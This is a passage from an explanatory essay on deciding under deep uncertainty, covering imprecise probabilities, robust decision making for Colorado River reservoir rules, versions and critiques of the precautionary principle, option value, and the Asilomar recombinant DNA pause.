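Elga (2012) later accepted a version of this reply in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He considers a person who uses the lowest-expected-value rule and looks ahead. She can see that if she takes A, she will also want B, because having both guarantees $5, and that if she rejects A, she will reject B and get nothing. She therefore takes both, so his original criticism does not apply to this rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue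 that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

However, the rule can require people who look ahead to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a woman puts the chance that it rained in Oslo yesterday at between 10 and 80 per cent. A friend who knows whether it rained tosses a fair coin and hides the result. The woman can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10, for an expected gain of $2.50. Before she decides, the friend offers to tell her whether the coin matches the weather, with heads standing for rain and tails for a dry day.

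If the friend says they match, heads is now as likely as rain, which could be as low as 10 per cent. If the friend says they don't match, heads is as likely as a dry day, which could be as low as 20 per cent. The bet's lowest expected value is negative in both cases, so she would refuse it. To keep the expected gain, she should be willing to pay the friend up to $2.50 to say nothing.

This would be an embarrassing rule for a government that needs to commission research. The trouble arises when new information turns a known chance into an unknown one. That is unusual, and most safety research is meant to narrow a range of probabilities, but new findings can also widen it, as they did when a cat caught something like BSE. Regulators can learn from Elga's bets to consider related decisions together, because two proposals that look too risky separately may offset each other's risks.

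### Robust decision making

A single range is too simple for problems in which population, technology and the weather are all uncertain. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such cases. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, reject the usual practice of using models to describe a best-estimate future. Planners use the models to test policies instead:

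1. List the possible policies and a wide variety of plausible futures.
2. Simulate every policy in every future.
3. Count the futures in which each policy meets a stated goal.
4. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
5. Improve the policies, test them again, and prefer one that does tolerably well in most futures.

The US government recently used this method on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026, and no one knows how dry the coming decades will be. Researchers have worked since 2004 to improve long-term forecasts, with limited success. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) says earlier plans failed to protect the reservoirs against drought partly because they relied on probabilities.

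Analysts tested each set of rules against 400 possible sequences of river flow. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. That is 10 feet above the level at which the dam can no longer generate electricity and may not reliably release enough water. The results below cover 2027 to 2039. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres, and Arizona, California and Nevada normally receive 7.5 million acre-feet a year between them.

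| Option | Largest planned cut in deliveries (million acre-feet a year, including assumed cuts to Mexico) | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Lake Mead stays above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% |
| Supply Driven (two versions) | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 72% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% |
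| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% |

No option does best on everything. One version of Supply Driven protects Lake Mead best, but both versions let Lake Powell fall too low in 65 per cent of futures. The size of the largest cut matters less than when cuts begin and how much water Lake Powell releases. Enhanced Coordination has a smaller maximum cut than the Preferred option but protects Lake Powell better, partly because its cuts start when the two lakes are still 60 per cent full.

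The analysts then looked for the conditions that make each option fail. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes a machine-learning algorithm that searches for the measure of river flow that best separates an option's successes from its failures. According to the final analysis, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at some point between 2027 and 2036 under the Preferred option if flow averaged 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less. Under Maximum Operational Flexibility, the threshold was 8.1 million. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, although the ten years to 2026 will probably average about 11.5 million.

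These thresholds are useful in the same way as break-even probabilities. A water manager can compare them with past droughts without first deciding how likely a worse drought is. Some droughts are too severe for any of the options. In the driest group of futures, Lake Mead was below 975 feet in 49 to 59 per cent of months, even under the three options that relied on large planned cuts to avoid forced ones. Forced cuts come when the lake is almost too low to release water.

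In August 2026 the government adopted the Preferred option (Department of the Interior, *Record of Decision*, 2026), a ten-year framework under which officials expect to issue new operating rules every two years. This option was not the most robust for either lake, but the Bureau of Reclamation defended it as a balance between protecting the dams and limiting cuts to water users. Robust decision making made the trade-offs of each option clearer, but officials still had to decide how much weight to give water security.

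### Who sets the range

The 58 per cent for the Preferred option depends on which futures the analysts chose, so it is not a 58 per cent chance of success. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the 400 they used. These included 36 sequences based on recent river flows, 64 from climate models, 100 with a continuing drying trend, and 50 based on a sixteenth-century drought. The other 150 combined climate projections with patterns from the more distant past.

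Before selecting those 150, the analysts removed 996 very wet sequences from the 5,600 available because they considered the high flows dubious. They may well have been right, but including wetter futures would have raised the options' scores for keeping the lakes high, and including more droughts would have lowered them. About half of the final 400 were drier than the average for 1988 to 2024.

Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), a group of Colorado River specialists, praised the approach in their comments on the draft but disagreed with some of these choices. They wanted the government to focus on the driest futures, since half of the years from 2000 to 2025 had been dry or critically dry by its own definitions. They also complained that the models assumed water use in the upper part of the basin would be 40 to 50 per cent higher than the recent average, and so exaggerated the risk of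 failure under every option. They acknowledged that the effect did not appear large in dry years.

The product example shows how much the choice of futures can matter. Suppose the goal is an expected gain of at least 0.5, and an analyst tests probabilities of harm spaced evenly between 0.0001 and 0.05. The pilot meets the goal at all of them, the ban at none, and permitting at 19 per cent. If the analyst instead puts the same number of test points in each tenfold step of the range, permitting meets the goal at 73 per cent. The pilot still comes first, but permitting's share has almost quadrupled without any new evidence about the product. The choice of goal also matters. If the goal were an expected gain of at least 5, only permitting would ever meet it.

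The same problem affects every rule that uses a range, and companies and campaigners both have reasons to exploit it. Under the lowest-expected-value rule, a company could get its product permitted by persuading the government to lower the upper limit from 0.05 to 0.008, and a campaigner could get it banned by persuading the government to raise the limit to 0.1. The best defence is to publish the evidence for each limit along with the points at which the decision would change.

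All these rules need a list of possible outcomes, so widening the range does not help with ignorance. A common remedy, discussed in Derbyshire (2026), *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, is to add a category for everything the analyst has not thought of. But nobody knows what probability to give this category, and if the probability chosen is too small, the analyst has to revise the others whenever a new danger appears.

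Derbyshire prefers a theory by the English economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured uncertainty by how surprised someone would be if an outcome happened. Degrees of surprise, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to one, so an analyst can add a new danger without changing the figures for the others. But the government still doesn't know how bad an unlisted harm would be. It can't even use maximin without knowing the worst outcome of each option, and a ban may also have unlisted harms.

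## The precautionary principle as a decision procedure

Many governments deal with virtual risks through the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. It became established in German environmental policy in the 1980s, and the European Union's treaty has included it since the 1990s. Officials can apply it without agreeing on the odds or listing every possible outcome. But Adams warned in 1998 that it becomes "an unreliable guide to action" when a risk is virtual, which is when governments most want to use it. Whether he was right depends a good deal on which version governments use.

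### Harm, evidence and action

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson divided the precautionary principle into three parts. The harm condition sets how bad the possible damage must be. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence there must be that an activity could cause that damage. The remedy is what the government should do when an activity meets both conditions. Two people can support the principle and still disagree about every case because they fill in these parts differently.

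The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective measures against environmental damage that might be serious or irreversible. This wording removes one excuse for waiting, but it doesn't require governments to act, and they can still decide that a measure costs too much.

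Weak versions like this have some value because they rule out an argument that industries under suspicion have often made, that there should be more proof before anyone regulates them. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that some critics still call these versions trivial, on the grounds that nobody claims a government needs certainty before it acts.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The text is in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, one of the organisers. The participants left out the word "serious", so any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough. They also called outright for precautionary measures and wanted whoever proposes the activity to bear the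 burden of proof.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is more detailed because the Commission wrote it to guide its own decisions. Officials first identify a possible harmful effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can. If the evidence is too incomplete, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk, officials may invoke the principle. Politicians then decide how much risk society will accept. They can ban the product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing. Any measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and comparable to measures in similar fields where the data are complete.

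| Version | Harm needed | Evidence needed | Action | Who has the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat, without full certainty | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Take precautionary measures | Whoever proposes the activity |
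| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may exceed the level of risk society has chosen to accept | Reasonable grounds for concern, after a scientific evaluation that can't determine the risk | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion | Decided case by case, unless the law already requires approval before sale |

The knowledge condition is the vaguest part of all three. The European Commission tells officials to take account of a minority view among scientists if the minority is credible and reputable. Disagreement alone could then be enough to show that a risk is uncertain. That fits Adams's definition of a virtual risk, but officials still have to decide which dissenters are credible. The European Court of Justice took a similar approach to mad cow disease in 1998, when it upheld the ban on exporting British beef and ruled that European institutions need not wait until a danger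 to health is fully apparent before acting.

### The burden of proof

Suppose again that the product's chance of harm could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.05, and that permitting it beats a pilot only if the chance is below 0.0081. The evidence can't show whether the chance is above or below that figure, so whichever side has the burden of proof will fail. The company can't sell the product freely if it has to show that the chance is below 0.0081, but it can if the government has to show that the chance is above it. Whoever assigns the burden of proof therefore decides, in effect, whether the product can be sold freely.

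European law assigns the burden of proof differently depending on the product. Companies need approval before they can sell medicines, pesticides or food additives, and the law treats these as dangerous until the companies have done the research to show otherwise. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The Commission was willing to shift the burden to producers in particular cases, but refused to make this a general rule.

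There is a good argument for shifting the burden of proof to the company. It usually knows the product best and will keep the profits, so it should pay for the tests. But no company can prove that a product is harmless, because even a large trial with no deaths can't rule out a small risk. A law that demands proof of safety therefore has to specify which tests are good enough. The cost of these tests can also keep out useful products that would earn too little to cover it, such as an old drug with a new use but an expired patent.

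Stirling objects that the phrase "burden of proof" combines several questions, including how strong the evidence must be, who has to persuade whom, and who pays for the research. A government can answer each one separately. For example, it could make the company pay for the tests but have an independent laboratory carry them out, so that the company doesn't control the results.

### The British test

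British government departments that want to rely on the principle are expected to answer questions in four stages. The Regulatory Policy Committee, or RPC, which checks the evidence behind proposed regulations, describes them in the RPC's *Using the precautionary principle* (2020):

1. Is there good reason to expect harm? Recorded cases of the harm are the best evidence, followed by harm from something similar. If a department has neither, it may rely on a strong theoretical argument.
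2. Would the harm be grave enough? Officials consider how severe it would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. They also consider what the precaution would do to innovation, investment and competition.
3. Is it impossible to assess the risk well enough, or soon enough, to act on the result?
4. How will the department review the decision as evidence comes in?

Thin evidence alone does not meet this test. If it did, a department could ban a food colouring simply because no one had studied it. Evidence may be thin because the danger is hard to study, because nobody has looked, or because there is nothing to find. The RPC therefore expects a department to make every effort to reduce the uncertainty first. The department must also show that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk in time to intervene effectively. If a six-month study could settle whether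 the colouring is harmful, and eating it for another six months would do no lasting damage, the department should order the study.

The British ban on cattle offal in 1989 would probably have passed each stage. The first is the hardest, because the closest analogy, scrapie, suggested that people were safe. But cattle had caught BSE from their feed, so the theory that people might catch it from food was reasonable. The possible harm was clearly grave enough for the second stage. The third is easy, because by the time anyone fell ill, people would have been eating the meat for years.

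The precautionary case for the 1997 ban on beef on the bone is much weaker, because government advisers had assessed the risk and found it low. A minister who wanted the ban would have had to defend it as a response to a small, known risk, which is harder than defending it as a precaution against an unknown one.

The test does little to stop a determined minister. The RPC comments on how well a department justifies using the principle, but does not fail a proposal for a weak justification. At the final stage it can fail a proposal only for poor work on the costs to businesses, including small firms.

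### Building a credible worst case

Officials who have decided to take precautions still have to decide how strict to be. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes how HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does this. HSE invokes the principle when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. It then constructs credible scenarios of how the harm could happen and makes assumptions about its likelihood and consequences. The scenarios range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. If HSE suspects that a chemical causes cancer, for example, it can assume that exposure will cause cancer, which puts the chemical under very strict controls.

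In the product example, a government could take the top of the credible range, a 0.05 chance of harm, as its scenario. The pilot is then the best option, with an expected value of 0.9. If the government instead assumes that the product is certainly harmful, a ban is best. The milder scenario gives the same answer as the lowest-expected-value rule, and the extreme one the same answer as maximin. Choosing a scenario is therefore much the same as choosing a decision rule, although it looks like a technical matter.

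Overestimates from worst-case assumptions also multiply. Suppose an assessor overestimates the dose people receive, the strength of the chemical and the number of people exposed, each by a factor of ten. None of these assumptions looks unreasonable, but the predicted number of cancers is 1,000 times too high. The Commission acknowledges that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but accepts this in exchange for some assurance that the risk isn't underestimated. This is a sensible trade if the precaution is cheap and harmless.

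HSE's scenarios can't include a harm nobody has imagined. HSE treats such ignorance as a separate problem, and its remedy is to consult people from many disciplines and publish its thinking early, so that others can point out what it has missed.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

Nitrites in bacon and ham stop bacteria from producing the toxin that causes botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can also turn into nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American regulators considered a ban, but nobody could find a single substitute that did everything nitrites do. A rule forbidding anything that might cause serious harm until someone proved it safe would have prevented regulators from either allowing nitrites, because of the cancer risk, or banning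 them, because of the botulism risk.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in his 2003 article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, if each carries some risk of serious harm. He considered this a general problem. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines, but some patients die waiting for good ones.

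Sunstein argued that people still think the principle gives clear advice because they notice dangers that are vivid or easy to remember and overlook the rest. They also mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and tend to assume nature is benign. Someone who notices the cancer risk from nitrites but forgets that they help prevent botulism will think the principle obviously requires a ban.

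Manson made the point with a more extreme version of the principle, under which a government must prevent any activity that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Someone might use it to demand deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. But the cuts could conceivably cause an economic depression, then political upheaval and finally a nuclear war. This chain is far-fetched, but the rule covers any possible catastrophe, so it forbids the cuts as well as the emissions.

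Adams's example is asteroid defence. By his account, NASA invoked the precautionary principle to argue for more powerful hydrogen bombs and rockets to fend off asteroids, even if the odds of needing them were one in a million. Meanwhile, Russia's defence minister was warning that his country might soon lose control of its nuclear systems. Adams asked whether the asteroids or the bombs were the greater danger to life on Earth. The principle can support building the bombs or forbid it, depending on whether officials apply it to asteroids or to nuclear weapons.

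Adams called this the ultimate virtual risk. The asteroid part is no longer virtual, because astronomers can now estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. But there is no comparable estimate of the chance that someone loses control of a nuclear arsenal.

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried in 2006 to turn the objection into a proof. He took the principle to mean that, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, a government should always prefer the one less likely to do so. He also assumed that, for any reduction in the chance of a good outcome, some reduction in the chance of a fatal one exactly makes up for it. Two options that balance in this way are equally good, but one is less likely to kill people, so under the principle the government must prefer it. With two further assumptions about consistent choice, the principle leads to a contradiction.

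*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* objects that three of Peterson's assumptions require the government to know all the possible states of the world, whereas the principle is most interesting when the government doesn't know them. Peterson replied that his theorem assumes nothing about what anyone knows. A simpler objection to the theorem is that real governments don't follow his version of the principle. Under the Rio wording they may reject measures that aren't cost-effective, and the Commission asks them to weigh costs and benefits. The proof is a good reason not to give safety absolute priority, but neither text gives it that priority.

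### Narrowing the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the critics in 2006 by restricting the principle to a few cases. He would use maximin only under three conditions, which he took from Rawls: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes that they can't accept. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, which excludes Manson's scenario in which emission cuts lead to nuclear war.

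To apply these conditions to the product example, the government has to know what the numbers stand for. A ban guarantees 0, and permitting the product might gain 10. Gardiner's principle applies only if society can do without that gain. It can if the product is a new shade of food colouring, but not if it is a crop that could prevent blindness in poor children. The government also has to decide whether losing 1,000 would be a catastrophe or just a large loss. And if scientists agree that the chance of harm is at most 0.05, it has to decide whether that is too much information to ignore.

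So Gardiner's version is coherent, but it can't guide decisions about most products. It also doesn't avoid probability entirely, because calling one outcome realistic and another far-fetched is a rough judgement about how likely they are.

In a 2015 book, Daniel Steel, another philosopher, offered a test that applies more widely. He argued that a precaution must be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that a government choosing among consistent precautions should prefer the less costly one.

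Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity for which scientists know a plausible mechanism that leads to catastrophe. They know of one for greenhouse gas emissions but not for a carbon tax that rises gradually, so the rule allows the tax and Manson's objection fails. The rule restricts the hydrogen bombs, because there are plausible mechanisms for a catastrophe with them as well as without them. But it allows telescopes that look for dangerous asteroids. It probably also allows the method NASA used in 2022, when the agency crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

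The test is harder to use when the only available precaution has a small but plausible chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The government could demand stronger evidence of both dangers and see whether one fails to meet the higher standard. But this comes close to asking which danger is more probable, the question nobody could answer in the first place.

### Precaution as a way of gathering evidence

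Stirling thinks that critics and many supporters of the precautionary principle wrongly treat it as a rule that produces decisions by itself. He sees it as a prompt to gather wider evidence and consider more options. It applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, so a regulator who bans nitrites without considering botulism is using it badly. He adds that precautions can also be labels, licences, stricter standards or rules about who pays if something goes wrong, rather than bans.

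Some of the methods he recommends are useful even against harms that nobody has identified. Assessors can look for warning signs such as persistence and mobility, because a chemical that lasts for decades and spreads easily could do widespread damage before anyone noticed. His example is MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed benign. He also wants assessors to study how people really handle a product throughout its life. For instance, designers had expected toxic chemicals called PCBs to stay inside electrical equipment, but the chemicals escaped when people took old equipment out of service.

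American regulators resolved the bacon dilemma by finding another option. In 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the formation of nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year after monitoring began, inspectors confirmed nitrosamines in almost no bacon, and that the changes did not weaken the protection against botulism.

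The Commission treats precaution as part of risk management, which starts after scientists have assessed the risk. Stirling thinks this is too late, because by then the people who set up the assessment have already chosen which harms and alternatives to study. He is right that these choices matter. If nobody asks the scientists about vitamin C, they won't assess it, however cautious the risk managers are later.

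This view avoids Sunstein's objection, since gathering evidence doesn't forbid anything. But a government could follow all of Stirling's advice, find that scientists still disagree about the product, and have no rule for the hardest part of the decision, choosing between a pilot and a ban. Stirling would have people argue openly about which values should take priority. That may be the most honest way to decide, but a company or a court could not predict the result from the principle.

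### False alarms and missed warnings

The argument about precaution is partly about history. If governments have often ignored warnings that proved right and seldom acted on warnings that proved wrong, they should probably be more cautious. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on this subject. All the case studies in the first, published in 2001, were missed warnings. For example, a British factory inspector reported the effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not completely ban asbestos until 1999.

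The editors of the first volume asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for examples by searching publications for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. Most came from a handful of publications, several by well-known critics of regulation.

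They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", which they defined as at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop again, which did not happen.
- In 1976 the American government began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
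- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that it does not do so in people.
- American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and which the World Health Organization judged safe in 1981.

In about a third of the 88 cases, the reviewers judged the risk real. Critics had called acid rain harmless, for instance, but a 1996 US government assessment found it had damaged some mountain forests. In another third, the reviewers thought the evidence was still inconclusive. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only one of several harms, or the precaution had created a new risk. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings and that fear of them is misplaced.

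The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) complained that the reviewers called many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. By his account, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and counted the lack of a known safe dose as evidence of danger. The undecided cases are also a problem. It is hard to show that something is harmless, so a harmless product can stay in the undecided group for decades. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

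The way the researchers found their cases is a more basic problem. To estimate how often precautions are unnecessary, they needed a representative sample of all precautions, but they had a list of those that critics had chosen to attack. The missed warnings in the 2001 volume were not a representative sample either, so nobody can calculate an error rate from either set or compare the two. It may also matter that Tickner was one of the 32 people at Wingspread, although the researchers published their criteria so that others could repeat the work.

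Their definition leaves out much of the harm that alarms cause. Many British parents refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella after a 1998 study suggested a link with autism. Large studies later found no link, but the case does not count as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Thousands of women became pregnant after the 1995 warning about contraceptive pills, but that warning would not count either, because the extra risk of blood clots was real. The reviewers also excluded precautions that created new risks, which were the kind that worried Sunstein.

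Even a reliable count would not show whether governments are too cautious, because the two kinds of error don't do equal harm. Suppose a government bans 100 products like the one in the example, each with a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. On average, 98 of the bans will be false alarms. The government gives up 980 units of benefit from the harmless products but avoids a loss of 2,000 from the two harmful ones, so it does better than if it had permitted all 100. It would do better still by running a pilot for each product.

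The swine flu programme can be judged in the same way. An outbreak at an army base in New Jersey had made twelve soldiers ill and killed one of them, and the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about 70,000 lives and $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar financial loss, the programme would have been worth the money at a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, even without counting any lives saved.

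But the vaccine also had risks. About 40 million people received it, and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis and death. One member of the advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. By some accounts, the director of the federal disease agency and a few members considered it during a break and decided the vaccine would take too long to reach people once an epidemic had begun.

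## Research before commitment

The adviser who wanted to make and store the swine flu vaccine was trying to keep a choice open. The government could have vaccinated people later if an epidemic had begun, but it could not undo a vaccination that had already made someone ill. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed how to include the value of waiting for information in a calculation, using the example of wild land that might be developed. An owner who builds can't restore the land after learning that it was worth more untouched, but one who waits can still build if development turns out to be worth more. New knowledge is therefore useful only to the owner who waited, and a simple comparison of the average benefits of building and preserving misses this advantage.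 The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The argument applies even to someone who cares only about expected value. Unlike maximin, it doesn't require any special fear of the worst outcome.

### The product over two periods

Suppose the government decides about the product now and again in five years. By then it will know whether the product is harmful, as long as it has permitted, piloted or tested it. The harm can occur only once, so a harmful product on open sale costs society 1,000 in total, and the government then withdraws it. Assume for now that laboratory research is free, but that the product stays off the market until the research is finished.

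| Plan | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value | If p = 0.015 | If p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit throughout | 10 + 10 | −1,000 | 20 − 1,020p | 4.70 | −184 |
| Pilot, then the right choice | 2 + 10 | −20 | 12 − 32p | 11.52 | 5.60 |
| Laboratory research, then the right choice | 0 + 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p | 9.85 | 8.00 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An irreversible step should meet a higher bar when more knowledge is coming. Without the pilot as an option, a government that had to permit or ban the product for good should permit it if p is below 0.0196, or about 1 in 51. If the government could do laboratory research first, it should permit the product immediately only if p is below 0.0099, or about 1 in 101. When p is 0.015, permitting the product immediately has a positive expected value, but it is a mistake because waiting for the laboratory results is worth about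 twice as much.

The pilot now beats a permanent ban if p is below 0.375, whereas in the single-period calculation it beat a ban only if p was below 0.091. The second period alone would raise the threshold to 0.167, because a pilot that ran for both periods and taught the government nothing would be worth 4 − 24p. Learning accounts for the rest of the increase, from 0.167 to 0.375.

Free laboratory research is never worse than a permanent ban, whatever p is. This result is useful for a virtual risk because experts who disagree about the odds can all accept it. But the pilot does better than laboratory research whenever p is below 0.091, which includes the whole credible range of 0.0001 to 0.05, because society earns a little from the product while it learns. The pilot lies between full development and none, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that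 some conclusions about option value have to change when a developer can choose such an option.

### Research that costs money or gives the wrong answer

If the research costs 1 unit, it is worth 9 − 10p, and a permanent ban is better when p is above 0.9. If it costs 4 units, a ban is better when p is above 0.6. If it costs more than 6.25 units, laboratory research is never the best plan, whatever the value of p.

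Tests can also be wrong. Suppose the test is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether the product is harmful or harmless. If the government follows the result, free research is worth 9.5 − 59.5p. At a p of 0.05, that is about 6.5, compared with 9.5 for a test that is never wrong. Wrongly clearing a harmful product accounts for 2.5 of the loss and wrongly banning a harmless one for only about 0.5, so the government should care most about how often the test misses a danger.

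If p is above 0.16, the government should ban the product even after an all-clear, because the chance that the result is wrong is too high given the stakes. The test then can't change the decision, so any money spent on it is wasted.

### When waiting does not pay

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". The assumption is often a poor one for new products. Even after long laboratory research, a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100,000 may not show up until very many people have taken the drug.

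If laboratory research can't provide any new information, the government gives up five years of benefits by waiting and then faces the same choice. When p is 0.005, permitting the product now is worth 14.9, while waiting and then permitting it is worth 4.95. The government would do better to allow controlled use and learn from that.

Caution can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that single-use investments, such as fishing fleets, can't easily be converted. A country that scraps its coal power stations early can't recover the money if global warming turns out to be mild, although if it waits and warming turns out to be severe, it can't easily remove the carbon dioxide it has emitted. In the product example, the company might dismantle its factory while the laboratory works. If rebuilding it costs 6 units, the research plan is worth only 4 − 4p, and the government should permit the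 product immediately at any p up to 0.0157, which removes most of the higher bar for immediate approval.

The argument is weaker still when people choose how much of something to use, rather than whether to use it. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) considered a good that may do damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. They showed that expecting to learn this leads people to take more precautions early on only if their prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain.

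The prospect of knowing more later has two opposing effects on how much precaution people take now. They will be able to respond better to the danger, so they have less need to hold back now. But they don't yet know how drastic that response will have to be, which leads prudent people to hold back more. In the formula economists commonly use, the second effect is stronger only if risk aversion, on the standard scale, is below 1. Weitzman thought about 2 was plausible. At that level, and leaving irreversibility aside, the prospect of better climate science is a reason to take less precaution now.

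Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept that irreversibility favours flexibility, but conclude that this provides only a weak economic basis for requiring research before commitment. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a step is all or nothing and irreversible, when little is lost by delay, and when people can learn about the step without taking it.

### Asilomar

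In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could give people cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to make such a bacterium but put the experiment off after other scientists objected.

In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

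About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They acknowledged that they couldn't estimate the risks, but decided that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to how dangerous each experiment might conceivably be. Experiments that seemed harmless needed only ordinary care. For more worrying ones, researchers would use specially equipped laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

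In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, and scientists then tested some of the fears. In one experiment, government researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. The agency relaxed its rules in 1979 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

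The pause was a good bet because it lasted only about seven months, it covered a small part of the field, and researchers could study the danger in sealed laboratories before the technique spread to factories. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it because the dangers had never been shown to exist, but his criticism relies on evidence that nobody had in 1974. A stronger criticism is that most people at the meeting wanted to get back to work, and that the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

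Later experience shows that scientists can slow down without losing a technology, at least when the rules include a way to relax them. It can't show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because a disaster might not have happened without them either.

### Mirror life

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary and discussed a new danger, mirror organisms. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use the same form of DNA and, with minor exceptions, the same forms of protein building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

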